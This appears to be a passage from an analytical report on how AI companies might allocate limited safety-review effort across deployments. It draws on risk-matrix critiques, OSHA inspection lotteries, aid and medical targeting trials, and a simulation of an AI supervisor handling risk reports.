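Suppose each company has 20 reviewer-weeks and a responsiveness of 0.1 everywhere. The table gives the harm each rule averts as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| How the team divides its weeks | High with high (per cent) | High with low (per cent) |
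|---|---|---|
| Equally | 60 | 80 |
| In proportion to exposure | 97 | 36 |
| In proportion to vulnerability | 97 | 93 |
| In proportion to exposure × vulnerability | 99.9 | 97 |

In the first company, a team could use any of the three indices and lose almost nothing. In the second, allocating the weeks by exposure averts less than half as much harm as splitting them equally.

### The general result

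Four deployments are too few for a general rule. Suppose instead that a company has many, and that E and v are jointly lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a two-dimensional bell curve. Let $s_E$ and $s_v$ be the standard deviations of ln E and ln v, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If $s_E$ is 1.5, a typical deployment has about 4.5 times more or less traffic than the median.

If the hazard rate is the same everywhere, ln H is ln E + ln v plus a constant. The covariance of ln E with ln H is then $s_E^2+\rho s_E s_v$, and the variance of ln H is $s_E^2+s_v^2+2\rho s_E s_v$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between log exposure and log harm:

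$$r=\frac{s_E+\rho s_v}{\sqrt{s_E^2+s_v^2+2\rho s_E s_v}}$$

When the two spreads are equal, this simplifies to

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

If exposure and vulnerability are jointly normal with correlation r, the more exposed of two randomly chosen deployments also has the more vulnerable users with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, compared with 1/2 for a random guess.

| ρ | Pairs in the right order if $s_v = s_E$ (per cent) | Pairs in the right order if $s_v = 2s_E$ (per cent) |
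|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 93 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 83 | 77 |
| 0 | 75 | 65 |
| −0.5 | 67 | 50 |
| −0.9 | 57 | 26 |

Ranking by exposure is worse than random when the numerator of r is negative, which happens when ρ is below $-s_E/s_v$. Since a correlation cannot be lower than −1, this is possible only if vulnerability varies more than exposure. Likewise, ranking by vulnerability is worse than random when ρ is below $-s_v/s_E$, which is possible only if exposure varies more. Ranking by the dimension that varies more is therefore never worse than random, and a team that can use only one dimension should use that one.

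In the original example, the log correlation is −0.92 and $s_E/s_v$ is 0.73, so the four products are past the threshold. Ranking by exposure still orders three of the six pairs correctly, because the formula describes a large number of deployments and a set of only four can depart from it.

Ranking deployments in the wrong order matters little if they do similar amounts of harm. When both spreads are 1.5 and ρ is −0.9, heavy traffic and low vulnerability nearly cancel, and a typical deployment's harm is within a factor of two of the median, compared with a factor of about 19 when ρ is 0.9. In the −0.9 case, exposure is a poor guide to harm, but an equal split of monitoring does fairly well because the harms are similar. Ranking by exposure does the most damage when ρ is strongly negative and vulnerability also varies much more than traffic, because some deployments are then far more harmful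 than others and the ranking tends to put them last.

### Whether vulnerability is worth measuring

A team that knows E, h and v exactly can ignore correlation, because multiplying them gives the deployment's expected harm however they are correlated. Correlation determines only how much the team loses by leaving one factor out, and therefore how much effort measuring that factor is worth.

In the company where deployments with high exposure also have high vulnerability, a team that allocates 20 reviewer-weeks a month according to exposure averts as much harm as a fully informed team could avert with 18.9. Knowing v is therefore worth about one reviewer-week a month. In the other company, the informed team would need only 4.6 reviewer-weeks, so knowing v is worth about 15 a month. A study of vulnerability that took two people four weeks would save as much reviewer time as it used within a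 month in the second company and after about seven months in the first.

The sign of the correlation matters even more because a team will only ever have a rough estimate of v. Suppose both spreads are 1.5 and the estimates of v are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. When ρ is 0.9, ranking by E times the estimated v ranks 93 per cent of pairs correctly, the same as ranking by exposure alone, so estimating v adds nothing. When ρ is −0.9, using the same rough estimate raises the share of correctly ranked pairs from 57 per cent with exposure alone to 74 per cent.

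Calculating ρ requires measuring v in at least some deployments. A company could start with a sample, as long as it includes some deployments with little traffic. But a small sample would give an imprecise estimate. If ten deployments gave a log correlation of −0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.86 to 0.19. The evidence from Claude only weakly suggests a negative correlation across deployments.

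### Cox's argument about risk matrices

Risk analysts have argued about this problem since 2008, mostly over risk matrices. A risk matrix is a grid like the earlier one for exposure and vulnerability, but with frequency on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a priority, usually shown as a colour. Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that matrices can be "worse than useless" for hazards whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated.

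Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out his simplest case. The matrix has two levels of frequency and two of severity. A hazard that is high on both gets high priority, one that is low on both gets low priority, and the other two cells get medium. All the hazards lie on a line:

$$\text{frequency}=z-\text{severity}$$

Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 with the cutoff at 0.5, and z is 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.3 has frequency 0.45. It gets low priority because it is low on both scales, and its risk (frequency × severity) is 0.135. A hazard with severity 0.1 has frequency 0.65. It gets medium priority, but its risk is only 0.065.

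Risk along the line is highest in the middle, where frequency and severity are equal, and falls towards both ends. The low-priority cell covers the middle third of the line, where risk is at least 0.125, and the medium cells cover the two ends, where it is less. Every hazard rated medium therefore has a lower risk than every hazard rated low. Whenever the matrix gives two hazards different priorities, it ranks them in the wrong order, while a coin flip would rank them correctly half the time.

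Negative correlation makes worse-than-random rankings possible, but whether they occur also depends on z and on where the cutoffs fall. If z is 1.2, the correlation is still exactly −1, but the line misses the low cell and passes through the high one. The middle of the line then gets high priority and the ends get medium, so the matrix never puts a smaller risk above a larger one.

Moving the cutoffs can't remove the problem altogether. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, an Eight to Late blog post on Cox's paper, explains that hazards of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, while the cells have horizontal and vertical sides. Any curve of equal risk therefore cuts through cells instead of following their borders. If a top-priority cell shared a side with a bottom-priority one, some hazards in the first would pose less risk than some in the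 second.

Cox also set three modest requirements for a matrix. Every hazard in the top category must be larger than every hazard in the bottom one. A small increase in both ratings must not move a hazard straight from the bottom category to the top. Equal risks should get the same colour, at least in the extreme categories. With three colours and three levels on each scale, only one colouring meets all three requirements. The lowest row and lowest column are green, the cell where both ratings are highest is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

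Such a matrix would not work well for the tutor for teenagers. The tutor is in the lowest exposure band, so it would be rated green no matter how vulnerable its users were. Cox's requirements rule out a higher priority for any deployment in that band, because the band extends down to zero traffic and includes deployments that do almost no harm.

Logarithmic scales reduce this problem. If each band covers a factor of ten, cells with the same range of expected harm lie on a diagonal, and the team can give them the same label. Two deployments in the same cell can still differ almost a hundredfold in expected harm, and a deployment can still have lower expected harm than one labelled a step below it. This can't happen when the labels are two steps apart, because their ranges of harm don't overlap.

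Risk matrices can also underrate frequent small harms. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under a US military standard. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, but the first is rated negligible in severity and gets medium priority, while the second gets high priority. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. The top frequency band was too broad to separate them. Similarly, a scale whose top band began at five million conversations would give the companion app and the general assistant the same rating.

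Krisper advises avoiding correlated factors, because if two scales always agree, the second adds nothing. That works for choosing which features to include in a score, but a team cannot drop v just because it is correlated with E, since both are part of the harm. The second scale also adds the most in the dangerous case.

### Why negative correlation may be common

Cox thought negative correlation might be common in practice because many lists of risks mix rare disasters with frequent nuisances. In the same passage, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018), Cox wrote that matrices can be very useful when the correlation is positive. Vatanpour and colleagues add that organisations have already worked to make the most serious hazards rare, which is another reason to expect negative correlation.

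The way a team draws up its list can have the same effect. Suppose a company has equal numbers of deployments in each of the four combinations of high and low exposure and vulnerability, so the correlation is zero. If the safety team leaves out the deployments that are low on both, the correlation among the remaining three groups is −0.5. If the company then fixes or closes the deployments that are high on both, the correlation between the two groups still on the list is −1. A safety team that inherits this list will see a correlation that comes from how the list was made, not from anything about the users.

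### A test on blood transfusions

Vatanpour and colleagues examined whether Cox's problem occurs with real hazards. They chose infections spread through donated blood because public health agencies had tried hard to estimate how often donors carried each one. They took frequencies for twelve infections in Canada from 1987 to 1996. They judged severity themselves, using criteria from the UK's National Health Service, on a scale from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease.

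Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (Spearman rank correlation of −0.81). For example, HIV was 10,000 times as severe as hepatitis G but 10,000 times as rare, so both had a risk of 0.1.

Vatanpour and colleagues placed the infections in a matrix with logarithmic scales, which put them in a sensible order. The Epstein-Barr virus, with a risk of 90, had medium priority, and every low-priority infection had a smaller risk. But risks in the low category ranged from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference, and a health service that relied on the matrix's colours would have treated all of those infections alike.

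Vatanpour and colleagues found an inversion, in which the matrix gives a smaller risk higher priority than a larger one, only after adding hypothetical hazards. No infection in their set had a frequency between about 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 100, so they fitted a curve to the twelve infections and generated four more hazards to fill the gap. The matrix gave medium priority to two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, but low priority to the TT virus, with a risk of 3. The two hazards were at the upper limits of what the curve allowed, so they show that an inversion could happen with data like these, but not that it would be common.

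The lognormal formula helps to explain why the real infections were so easy to rank. In these data, the log spread of frequency is about 1.6 times that of severity, so ranking by frequency alone can't do worse than random. Frequency has a log correlation of 0.82 with risk and puts the four largest risks in the right order. Ranking by severity alone does worse than random, with a log correlation of −0.34, because it puts HIV and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease at the top. A company whose traffic varied more than its users' vulnerability would likewise do better to rank by traffic than by vulnerability.

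### The case for keeping matrices

Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that their test confirmed Cox's concern, but that the concern had limited practical scope. They would keep using matrices to start discussions about what could go wrong, provided the result informs the decision rather than replacing it. They also describe a fix that Alberta, Canada, uses in its drinking water safety plans. Assessors give each category a number and multiply the two numbers, and the product determines the hazard's priority. This probably avoids rankings that are worse than random, but only if the numbers are roughly right.

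The most common defence of matrices is that better data don't exist. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, replies that experts make systematic errors in judging probabilities, and that sorting their guesses into bands does not correct those errors. He would have the same experts help build a quantitative model instead. That is reasonable for his example, earthquakes, because geologists have long records. It is less convincing for v, where a model would also contain mostly guesses. Even so, a team that can say whether v is nearer 1 or 30 has already given a number, and it loses information by writing "high" instead.

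A paper summarised in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, found no published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions. Cox made a similar complaint in 2008. However, a small team may need to compare a matrix with having no system at all, and nobody seems to have tested that either.

### When heavy users are the vulnerable ones

The homeland security formula for terrorism risk has a related weakness. Among other objections, Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula does not adjust for correlation among its three parts.

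That seems to contradict the claim that the product is immune to correlation, but the two concern different products. Multiplying the true values for a single user gives the right answer for that user. Multiplying three averages does not give the average of the products. For N users whose exposure and vulnerability vary, with the hazard rate left out because it is the same for everyone, the correct total is

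$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} E_i v_i = N\left(\bar E\,\bar v+\operatorname{cov}(E,v)\right)$$

Suppose a deployment has ten users. Nine have 10 conversations a month and a v of 1, and the tenth has 100 conversations and a v of 10. Multiplying each user's conversations by their v and adding the results gives 90 + 1,000 = 1,090. The averages are 19 conversations and a v of 1.9, and multiplying them for ten users gives 361. The difference is 729, which equals the covariance of 72.9 multiplied by ten users.

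If the most vulnerable user has only 10 conversations and one of the others has 100, the averages stay the same but the true total falls to 280. Multiplying the averages now overstates the harm by 29 per cent.

A third correlated factor makes the error larger. If the heavy user in the first case also gets harmful replies twice as often as everyone else, the true total rises to 2,090, but multiplying the three averages gives 397, less than a fifth of that. Evidence from chatbot users suggests that exposure, vulnerability and the hazard rate may all rise together within a deployment, which is when multiplying averages underestimates the total most.

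This kind of error can reverse a ranking of deployments. A second deployment might have ten users, each with 20 conversations and a v of 2.5. Its true total is 500, and multiplying the averages gives the same figure. It looks worse than the first deployment when judged by averages (500 against 361), but it does less than half the harm (500 against 1,090).

Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, make the same point about terrorism scores. When a defender of the formula complained that their toy examples proved nothing about real applications, they replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Their examples do disprove the claim that the formula always ranks risks correctly, but they don't show how often it fails, which is why tests like the one on blood transfusions are useful.

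For a deployment, the simplest correction is to average v over conversations instead of users. In the first deployment, v averages 1.9 over users but 5.7 over conversations, and multiplying 5.7 by the 190 conversations gives the right total. A random sample of conversations produces this average automatically, while a survey of users produces the per-user average, which is too low here.

The correction matters for allocation only if it differs between deployments. If multiplying averages understated harm threefold everywhere, the best division of the 20 weeks would not change, because it depends on the relative sizes of the harms. The company would still undervalue an extra reviewer by a factor of three. If instead only the companion app's harm is understated, and is really 450 units rather than 150, the best allocation gives the app 17.4 weeks instead of 10.1 and leaves the tutor with less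 than a day.

### Correlation with responsiveness

The first week of work in a deployment averts about k × H, where k is responsiveness and H is expected harm. The two can be correlated, just as vulnerability and exposure can, and the lognormal result applies again with H in place of E and k in place of v. Choosing where to start by ranking deployments by expected harm is worse than choosing at random if the correlation between log harm and log responsiveness is below $-s_H/s_k$.

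Suppose the four products in the original example have responsiveness values of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. If the more harmful products are also the more responsive ones, the best allocation of 20 weeks averts 193 units of harm. The companion app gets 10.2 weeks, the assistant 9.4 and the tutor 0.4. If the order of responsiveness is reversed, the best allocation averts 91 units. The tutor then gets 8.5 weeks, the assistant 7.7 and the companion app 3.8.

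Dividing the weeks in proportion to expected harm averts 96 per cent of the maximum in the first case and 95 per cent in the second. In these cases, the correlation halves the harm the team can avert but barely changes the loss from ignoring k. That loss can be larger in more extreme cases. It was 13 per cent when only the companion app had a k of 0.02.

There appear to be no published estimates of k for AI products, so we can only guess the sign of this correlation. Harmful replies to vulnerable people may cluster in a few subjects, such as suicide, for which a company can write and test a standard response. Harm may also build up slowly over long conversations, with no single fault to fix.

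Responsiveness also depends on users when the intervention is an offer of help. Suppose a monitor flags users who seem to be in trouble, and the company offers each a call with a counsellor. Some will decline, some unflagged users will ask for a call anyway, and the counsellors can take only a limited number of calls. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses this arrangement for hospitals, schools and public services.

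In the main example, 100 people would benefit from a service by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an algorithm ranks them perfectly by benefit. A person asks for the service with probability 0.1 if nobody contacts them and 0.6 if the algorithm flags them. There are 20 places, and if more people ask, the provider picks among them at random.

| Share of people flagged (per cent) | Expected requests | People served | Total benefit |
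|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 15 | 9.75 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 14.0 |
| 30 | 25 | 20 | 14.2 |
| 40 | 30 | 20 | 14.0 |

Flagging 10 per cent leaves places empty. Flagging 20 per cent fills them exactly, but eight of the 20 places go to people who asked unprompted and who benefit by only 0.4 on average. Flagging 30 per cent creates more demand than the provider can meet, but total benefit rises slightly because flagged people get a larger share of the places. Flagging 40 per cent adds people who benefit too little to be worth flagging. Chan and colleagues call the loss of places to people who need them less "cannibalization".

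They then simulate 1,000 people in three equal groups that differ in both how often they ask unprompted and how much they benefit. When the correlation between the two is 0.9, unprompted requests come mostly from people who need the service, and the provider can be selective about whom it flags. When it is −0.9, requests come mostly from those who need the service least, and the provider has to flag more people to keep them from taking the places. For example, if groups with average benefits of 0.525, 0.35 and 0.175 ask at rates of 20, 10 and 0 per cent, the average benefit per unprompted request is 0.47. If the rates are reversed, it is 0.23.

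If the heavy users are the vulnerable ones, user reports may also tend to come from people worth reaching, because heavy users have more chances to file them. But users whom a chatbot has misled are often pleased with it and may not report it, so the company would have to look for them itself.

Chan and colleagues also let the effect of a flag vary with predicted risk. They again use three equal groups, in which flagging raises the chance of a request by 0.4 on average. This time the effect is larger for the high-risk group and smaller for the low-risk one. Every rule they test then achieves more, including simple ones such as flagging a fixed share of people. But the optimum improves too, so the simple rules don't always get closer to it, and ignoring capacity is still unsafe even when the correlation is favourable.

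Their formal analysis covers only this favourable case. If people at higher risk respond less, they say, the competition for places gets worse and the choice of threshold matters even more. That case may be more relevant to chatbots, since a user who is convinced that the chatbot has revealed a conspiracy may be the least likely to accept a call from the company that runs it. If an accepted call prevents harm in proportion to v, offering one to a user with a v of 40 who accepts 5 per cent of the time has an expected benefit of 2, compared with 5 for a user with a v of 10 who accepts half the time.

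## Comparisons of targeting rules in simulations and in the field

Offering help to users who are likely to accept it, rather than to those with the most to lose, averts more harm only if the company can predict who will accept. Researchers in workplace safety, aid and medicine have tested this kind of prediction by applying different targeting rules to the same cases. The closest comparison for AI is a simulation, which measures how serious the selected reports are but not how much acting on them helps.

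### A simulated AI supervisor

Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated a supervisor, such as a regulator or a company's ethics board, with half the capacity it needs to handle the reports of AI risks it receives. In an average month, it receives 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised crowdsourcing such as public red-teaming events, and five from experts. The simulation covers 15 months, and the supervisor uses the first three to learn how much work the reports involve.

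Each report has a handling cost, an accessibility a (how easily someone could run into the problem or exploit it, from 0 to 1) and a potential damage d. Its priority score is

$$p=\log(1+a\,d)$$

Accessibility corresponds roughly to E × h, and damage to v. Cebrian and colleagues assume that experts report problems that are harder to reach but more serious than those users report. With their settings, accessibility averages 0.29 for expert reports and 0.71 for user reports, but the problems experts report are on average at least ten times as damaging and cost about five times as much to handle. These assumptions build a negative correlation between exposure and severity into the simulation.

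Four policies were run 100 times each. The supervisor took reports in order of arrival, at random, by priority score, or by priority score adjusted to cover more types of risk. The last column of the table shows average damage divided by average cost.

| Policy | Damage per report handled | Cost per report handled | Damage per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority with diversity | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |
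| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |

The priority policy handles 2.7 times as much damage per report as random selection, but only twice as much per unit of effort, because the reports it selects take longer. Covering more types of risk reduces the damage handled by 18 per cent per report, but by only 5 per cent per unit of effort. The gap between the bottom two rows is probably due to chance, since the order in which reports arrive is unrelated to their damage. A few extreme reports can shift these averages a lot. Under the priority policy, one report in a hundred had damage above 6,200.

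The logarithm in the score doesn't change the ranking of the reports, but it matters if the supervisor picks the set with the highest total score, as the paper's formula for the priority policy specifies. Three reports with an a × d of 10 have a combined score of 7.2, more than the 6.9 of a single report with an a × d of 1,000. The high average cost of the chosen reports suggests that the simulation instead works down the list from the top score, which avoids the problem.

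### When neglected sources report less

Cebrian and colleagues then let the supervisor's choices affect later reports. Each source s has an incentive to report, I, which changes every month:

$$I_s(t+1)=I_s(t)\left[1+\gamma\left(\pi_s(t)-\beta\right)\right]$$

Here π is the share of the source's reports that the supervisor handles, β is the share that the source expects it to handle, and γ is how quickly the source reacts. The incentive stays between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose users expect the supervisor to handle half of their reports but it handles a fifth, and γ is 0.5. Their incentive falls by 15 per cent a month and reaches the lower limit in the fifth month.

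Cebrian and colleagues ran a version in which the risks change too. Each type of risk becomes rarer as the supervisor handles more reports about it, and otherwise recovers by a fixed amount each month. In this version, the experts' incentive rose, while the incentives of users and crowdsourcing projects fell. Security and alignment problems became rarer, but problems with user experience and content moderation came back.

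This result follows largely from the simulation's assumptions. Only ordinary users report problems with user experience and content moderation, so a supervisor that neglects users also neglects those problems. Cebrian and colleagues had no data on how quickly real people give up reporting. The same feedback loop is still plausible at a company. If nobody answers complaints from the companion app, its users may stop sending them, and the app will look safer than it is.

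Cebrian and colleagues also applied the model to WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to April 2024. They used a classifier to rate the 152,296 conversations with toxic content for insults, threats, obscenity and similar language. Each conversation's highest rating determined its damage, the sum of its ratings its cost, and the number of exchanges its accessibility. The priority policy dealt with the most damaging conversations early, while first come, first served mixed them with the rest.

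This result was almost guaranteed because the policy sorts conversations by a score that includes damage, though Cebrian and colleagues treat it as validation. The classifier is also a poor measure of v. It can give a high rating to a bored user who types an insult and a rating near zero to a friendly reply that confirms someone's delusion.

In both versions, the damage described in the reports a supervisor handles is different from the harm the supervisor averts. Cebrian and colleagues assume that handling a report leads to a fix, such as a patch or a better filter. If the experts' reports describe problems that nobody knows how to fix, a supervisor could handle reports covering most of the damage and avert very little of it. They acknowledge that their model simplifies a complex process and call for data from real supervisors.

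### Workplace inspections

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects fewer than 1 per cent of the workplaces it oversees each year. A lottery in one of its programmes let researchers measure how many injuries inspections prevent. Each year OSHA listed about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates and about 7,000 with the next highest. If a local office couldn't inspect its whole list, it entered the number it could inspect, and software picked that many at random. The workplaces not picked served as a comparison group.

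*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used these lotteries to compare workplaces chosen for inspection with those passed over, using the lists from 2001 to 2010. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep someone off work for at least a day) over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that reviews policy trials, judged the study well conducted and called its estimate conservative, because OSHA inspected 24 per cent of the passed-over workplaces within three years.

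Johnson and colleagues then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have averted under two other targeting rules. One used machine learning to predict which workplaces would have the most injuries. The other used a causal forest, a method that looks for groups that respond differently to the same treatment, to predict where an inspection would avert the most injuries. OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries as it did by targeting the largest estimated effects, and nearly that many by targeting the most predicted injuries. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the same researchers put the possible gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers and nearly $1 billion in social benefits over the decade.

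The two rules may be even closer than that. In their online appendix, Johnson and colleagues report a check on 4,785 cases from the 2007–2010 lists. Assignment to inspection averted an average of 0.79 to 0.97 injuries a year at the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, depending on which years they used to train the model, and 0.59 to 0.66 at the workplaces with the largest estimated effects. The standard errors are around 0.3, so these data do not show which rule is better.

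One would expect a near tie if inspections removed about the same percentage of injuries everywhere, because inspections would then prevent the most injuries at the workplaces that had the most. Ranking deployments by expected harm works for the same reason when all deployments are equally responsive to monitoring.

Part of the gain over OSHA's rule may come from accounting for exposure. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 full-time workers, while the two alternatives use the number of injuries, which also reflects how many workers are exposed. Suppose a workshop with 50 workers has six injuries a year and a factory with 1,000 workers has 80. OSHA's rule would put the workshop first because its rate is higher (12 against 8). But if an inspection removes 9 per cent of injuries at either workplace, it averts about half an injury a year at the workshop and about seven at the factory.

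These comparisons have several limits. OSHA never used the alternative rules, so their results are estimates from past data. Every workplace in the sample was already on a list of dangerous workplaces. Average injury rates were 12.8 on the first list and 7.0 on the second, compared with 2.3 for all private workplaces, so the study doesn't show how well the rules would choose among ordinary workplaces. Employers also reported their own injuries, and an inspection could lead them to keep better records or hide more injuries. Johnson and colleagues focused on serious injuries partly because employers are less likely to misreport them.

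OSHA still relies mainly on reported rates. According to Claims Journal (2025), its current programme selects workplaces with high or rising rates, along with some that report suspiciously low rates and some that fail to report.

### Cash transfers

An aid programme can give money to the poorest people or to those it would help most. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, studied a charity's cash transfers in Kenya. They used machine learning to predict from easily observed characteristics how poor a household was and how much the money would help it. They found that choosing recipients by poverty alone was unattractive unless the planner had an extremely strong preference for redistribution.

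A redistributive planner values a gain for a poorer household more than an equal gain for a richer one. Suppose a transfer would raise one household's monthly spending by $10 and a slightly less poor household's by $20. The planner should choose the poorer household only if it values an extra dollar for that household more than twice as much as an extra dollar for the other.

The result depends on how well a planner can predict who will benefit. In the 2022 version of the paper, Haushofer and colleagues warned that simpler prediction models could lead to a different conclusion. An aid agency that copied the approach but used a simpler model might pick the wrong rule.

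### Risk and benefit in five trials

Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, made the same comparison with data from five randomised trials. For each trial, they trained one model to predict how badly people would do without help and another to predict how much the help would improve their outcome. They then compared the average benefit among the people who would have been chosen using each model.

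| Help offered | Outcome | Targeting by estimated benefit compared with targeting by risk |
|---|---|---|
| Large one-off grants to poor families in India | Family spending | No clear difference |
| Job training in the US | Income in 1978 | Possibly better, but uncertain |
| Liquorice solution for surgical patients | Throat pain after four hours | No clear difference |
| Acupuncture for chronic headaches | Headache severity after a year | No clear difference |
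| Small kindergarten classes in Tennessee | Test scores | Clearly better |

People at higher risk seemed to benefit more in most of the trials, but not in the job training trial. The estimates were too imprecise to be sure of the pattern in any of them. Targeting by risk tended to do slightly better than choosing people at random, but these estimates were also very uncertain.

Sharma and Wilder attribute the poor performance of targeting by estimated benefit to the data. To see what better data might achieve, they targeted people using their actual outcomes, which no real programme could know beforehand. Targeting by benefit was then clearly better in all five trials. That advantage is probably inflated, because they seem to have used the same noisy outcomes both to choose people and to evaluate the choice.

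They also deleted data selectively, for example by removing the treated people who had done best, to imitate the bias in records that don't come from a trial. With knowledge of actual outcomes, targeting by benefit produced at least as much total benefit as targeting by risk, even when the bias was fairly severe. Giving more weight to people at high risk seldom reversed the result. Where targeting by benefit worked at all, a planner usually had to give someone at the 75th percentile of risk about 4.5 times as much weight as someone at the 25th before targeting by risk became better, although heavy bias sometimes lowered this figure. With ordinary data, targeting by risk did as well as targeting by benefit in the Indian and throat-pain trials, even without extra weight.

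### Blood pressure

Doctors usually treat patients with high blood pressure because they are at high risk. *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach in blood pressure management*, by Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, compares this approach with treating the patients who would benefit most, using data on 10,672 people from two trials that randomly assigned patients to intensive or standard treatment. The high-risk rule gave intensive treatment to everyone with a systolic pressure of at least 130. The high-benefit rule gave it to everyone for whom a causal forest estimated any benefit.

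About 79 per cent of the people above the threshold stood to benefit, as did many people below it. Intensive treatment lowered the three-year chance of a heart attack, stroke or similar event by an average of 1.7 percentage points among people chosen by the high-risk rule and 9.4 points among those chosen by the high-benefit rule.

That second figure looks too large. The median participant had a predicted risk of about 23 per cent over ten years, or roughly 7 per cent over three, so the average benefit would exceed a typical participant's entire risk. Some participants were at much higher risk, but selecting people by their estimated benefit can also select those whose benefit has been overestimated. Inoue and colleagues tried to prevent this by estimating each person's benefit with a model trained on other people, and they say the approach still needs validation.

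The two rules also had no fixed budget. Each treated everyone who met its condition, whereas a safety team with 20 reviewer-weeks has to leave some cases unreviewed. The comparison supports the idea that risk and benefit can differ, but it doesn't show how much a team with limited capacity would gain by ranking patients or deployments by benefit.

Benefit can also depend on combinations of traits that doctors would not think to check. A later review, *The High-benefit Approach*, describes an analysis of one of the two trials in which the effect of intensive treatment among Black participants varied with whether they lived alone. Researchers found this pattern after the trial ended, so it could be a coincidence, and basing hospital treatment on it would be risky.

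### When a biased score ranks better

Individual benefits are hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same person both with and without help. In *The Amenability Framework*, Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025) argue that a score predicting something else can rank people by benefit better than a direct estimate. Their main example is advertising, where a campaign might change the decisions of only 200 or 300 people in 100,000. Predicting who is interested in a product is much easier than estimating how much an advertisement would influence each person.

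They illustrate the argument with a simple model. Suppose that people's true benefits have a standard deviation of 1/λ, while the true values of the score have a standard deviation of λ. The correlation between the two is ρ, and the estimates of both contain random error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates then have these correlations with the true benefit:

$$\text{estimated benefit: }\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}\qquad \text{score: }\frac{\lambda\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}$$

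The score is the better guide when λρ is greater than 1. If λ is 2, for example, a ρ above 0.5 is enough. With a ρ of 0.6, the score's correlation with true benefit is 0.54, compared with 0.45 for the estimated benefit. But a λ of 2 requires the score to have four times the signal-to-noise ratio of the estimated benefit. If λ is 1.2, ρ has to exceed 0.83, and if λ is 1 or less, the score is never the better guide.

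Bias can also directly help a team rank deployments correctly. Suppose a week of review would avert 10 units of harm in one deployment and 8 in another, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 units. The team would rank the two correctly 61 per cent of the time. If its method also overestimated the first deployment by 5 units, that would rise to 84 per cent, because the bias would push the two estimates further apart. If it overestimated the second by 5 units instead, the team would rank them correctly only 34 per cent of the time.

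Fernández-Loría and Loría report that, in their own advertising data, a predictive score ranked people better than estimated effects did. They also cite a study of reminders for students to renew their financial aid, in which predicting what students would do could be more useful than estimating how the reminder would affect them.

A risk score can still fail when some people are beyond help. Fernández-Loría and Loría compare influencing a decision to pushing someone into a swimming pool, which is easiest if the person is standing near the edge. The same reasoning applies to preventing harm. Suppose people come to harm when the pressures on them exceed a threshold, those pressures follow a bell curve, and help reduces them by half a standard deviation for everyone. The results are then as follows.

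| Chance of harm without help (per cent) | Reduction due to help (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 9 |
| 50 | 19 |
| 84 | 15 |
| 98 | 4 |

Ranking by risk picks the right people as long as nobody's risk is above about 60 per cent. Judging by the Claude and ChatGPT figures, almost every user is probably far below that level. The exceptions may include people deep in a delusional spiral, who are the most likely to come to harm and the hardest to reach.

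The argument's main weakness is that measuring ρ requires some evidence about benefit. A small trial can help, since comparing the average benefit of people with high and low scores takes much less data than estimating a benefit for each person. As a team collects more data, its estimates of benefit become less noisy, and the case for a biased score weakens.

### What carries over to AI deployments

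The OSHA study and the five trials suggest that predicted harm is a reasonable starting point when nobody knows how responsive each deployment is. In most of these comparisons, targeting by estimated benefit did not clearly beat targeting by predicted risk. A safety team would therefore rank red-team exercises by expected harm until it has evidence on k.

Targeting AI safety monitoring won't necessarily produce gains of the same size as targeting OSHA inspections. An OSHA inspection and a red-team exercise both look for hazards that someone can then remove, but a factory owner faces fines and has a limited number of machines to fix. There is no reason to expect red-teaming to avert 9 per cent of the harm in a deployment, or the same percentage in a companion app as in a coding tool. AI products may also vary more in how they respond to monitoring than workplaces did in how they responded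 to inspections.

A company also cannot copy the method directly. Johnson and colleagues used data from thousands of workplaces to learn where inspections worked best. A company with four products cannot train a causal forest on four cases, although it could compare many users or flags within each product.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that no company appears to have published a randomised trial showing how much harm monitoring or human review averts. Without one, a company can count the flags it has read and the faults it has fixed, but it can only guess what would have happened otherwise.

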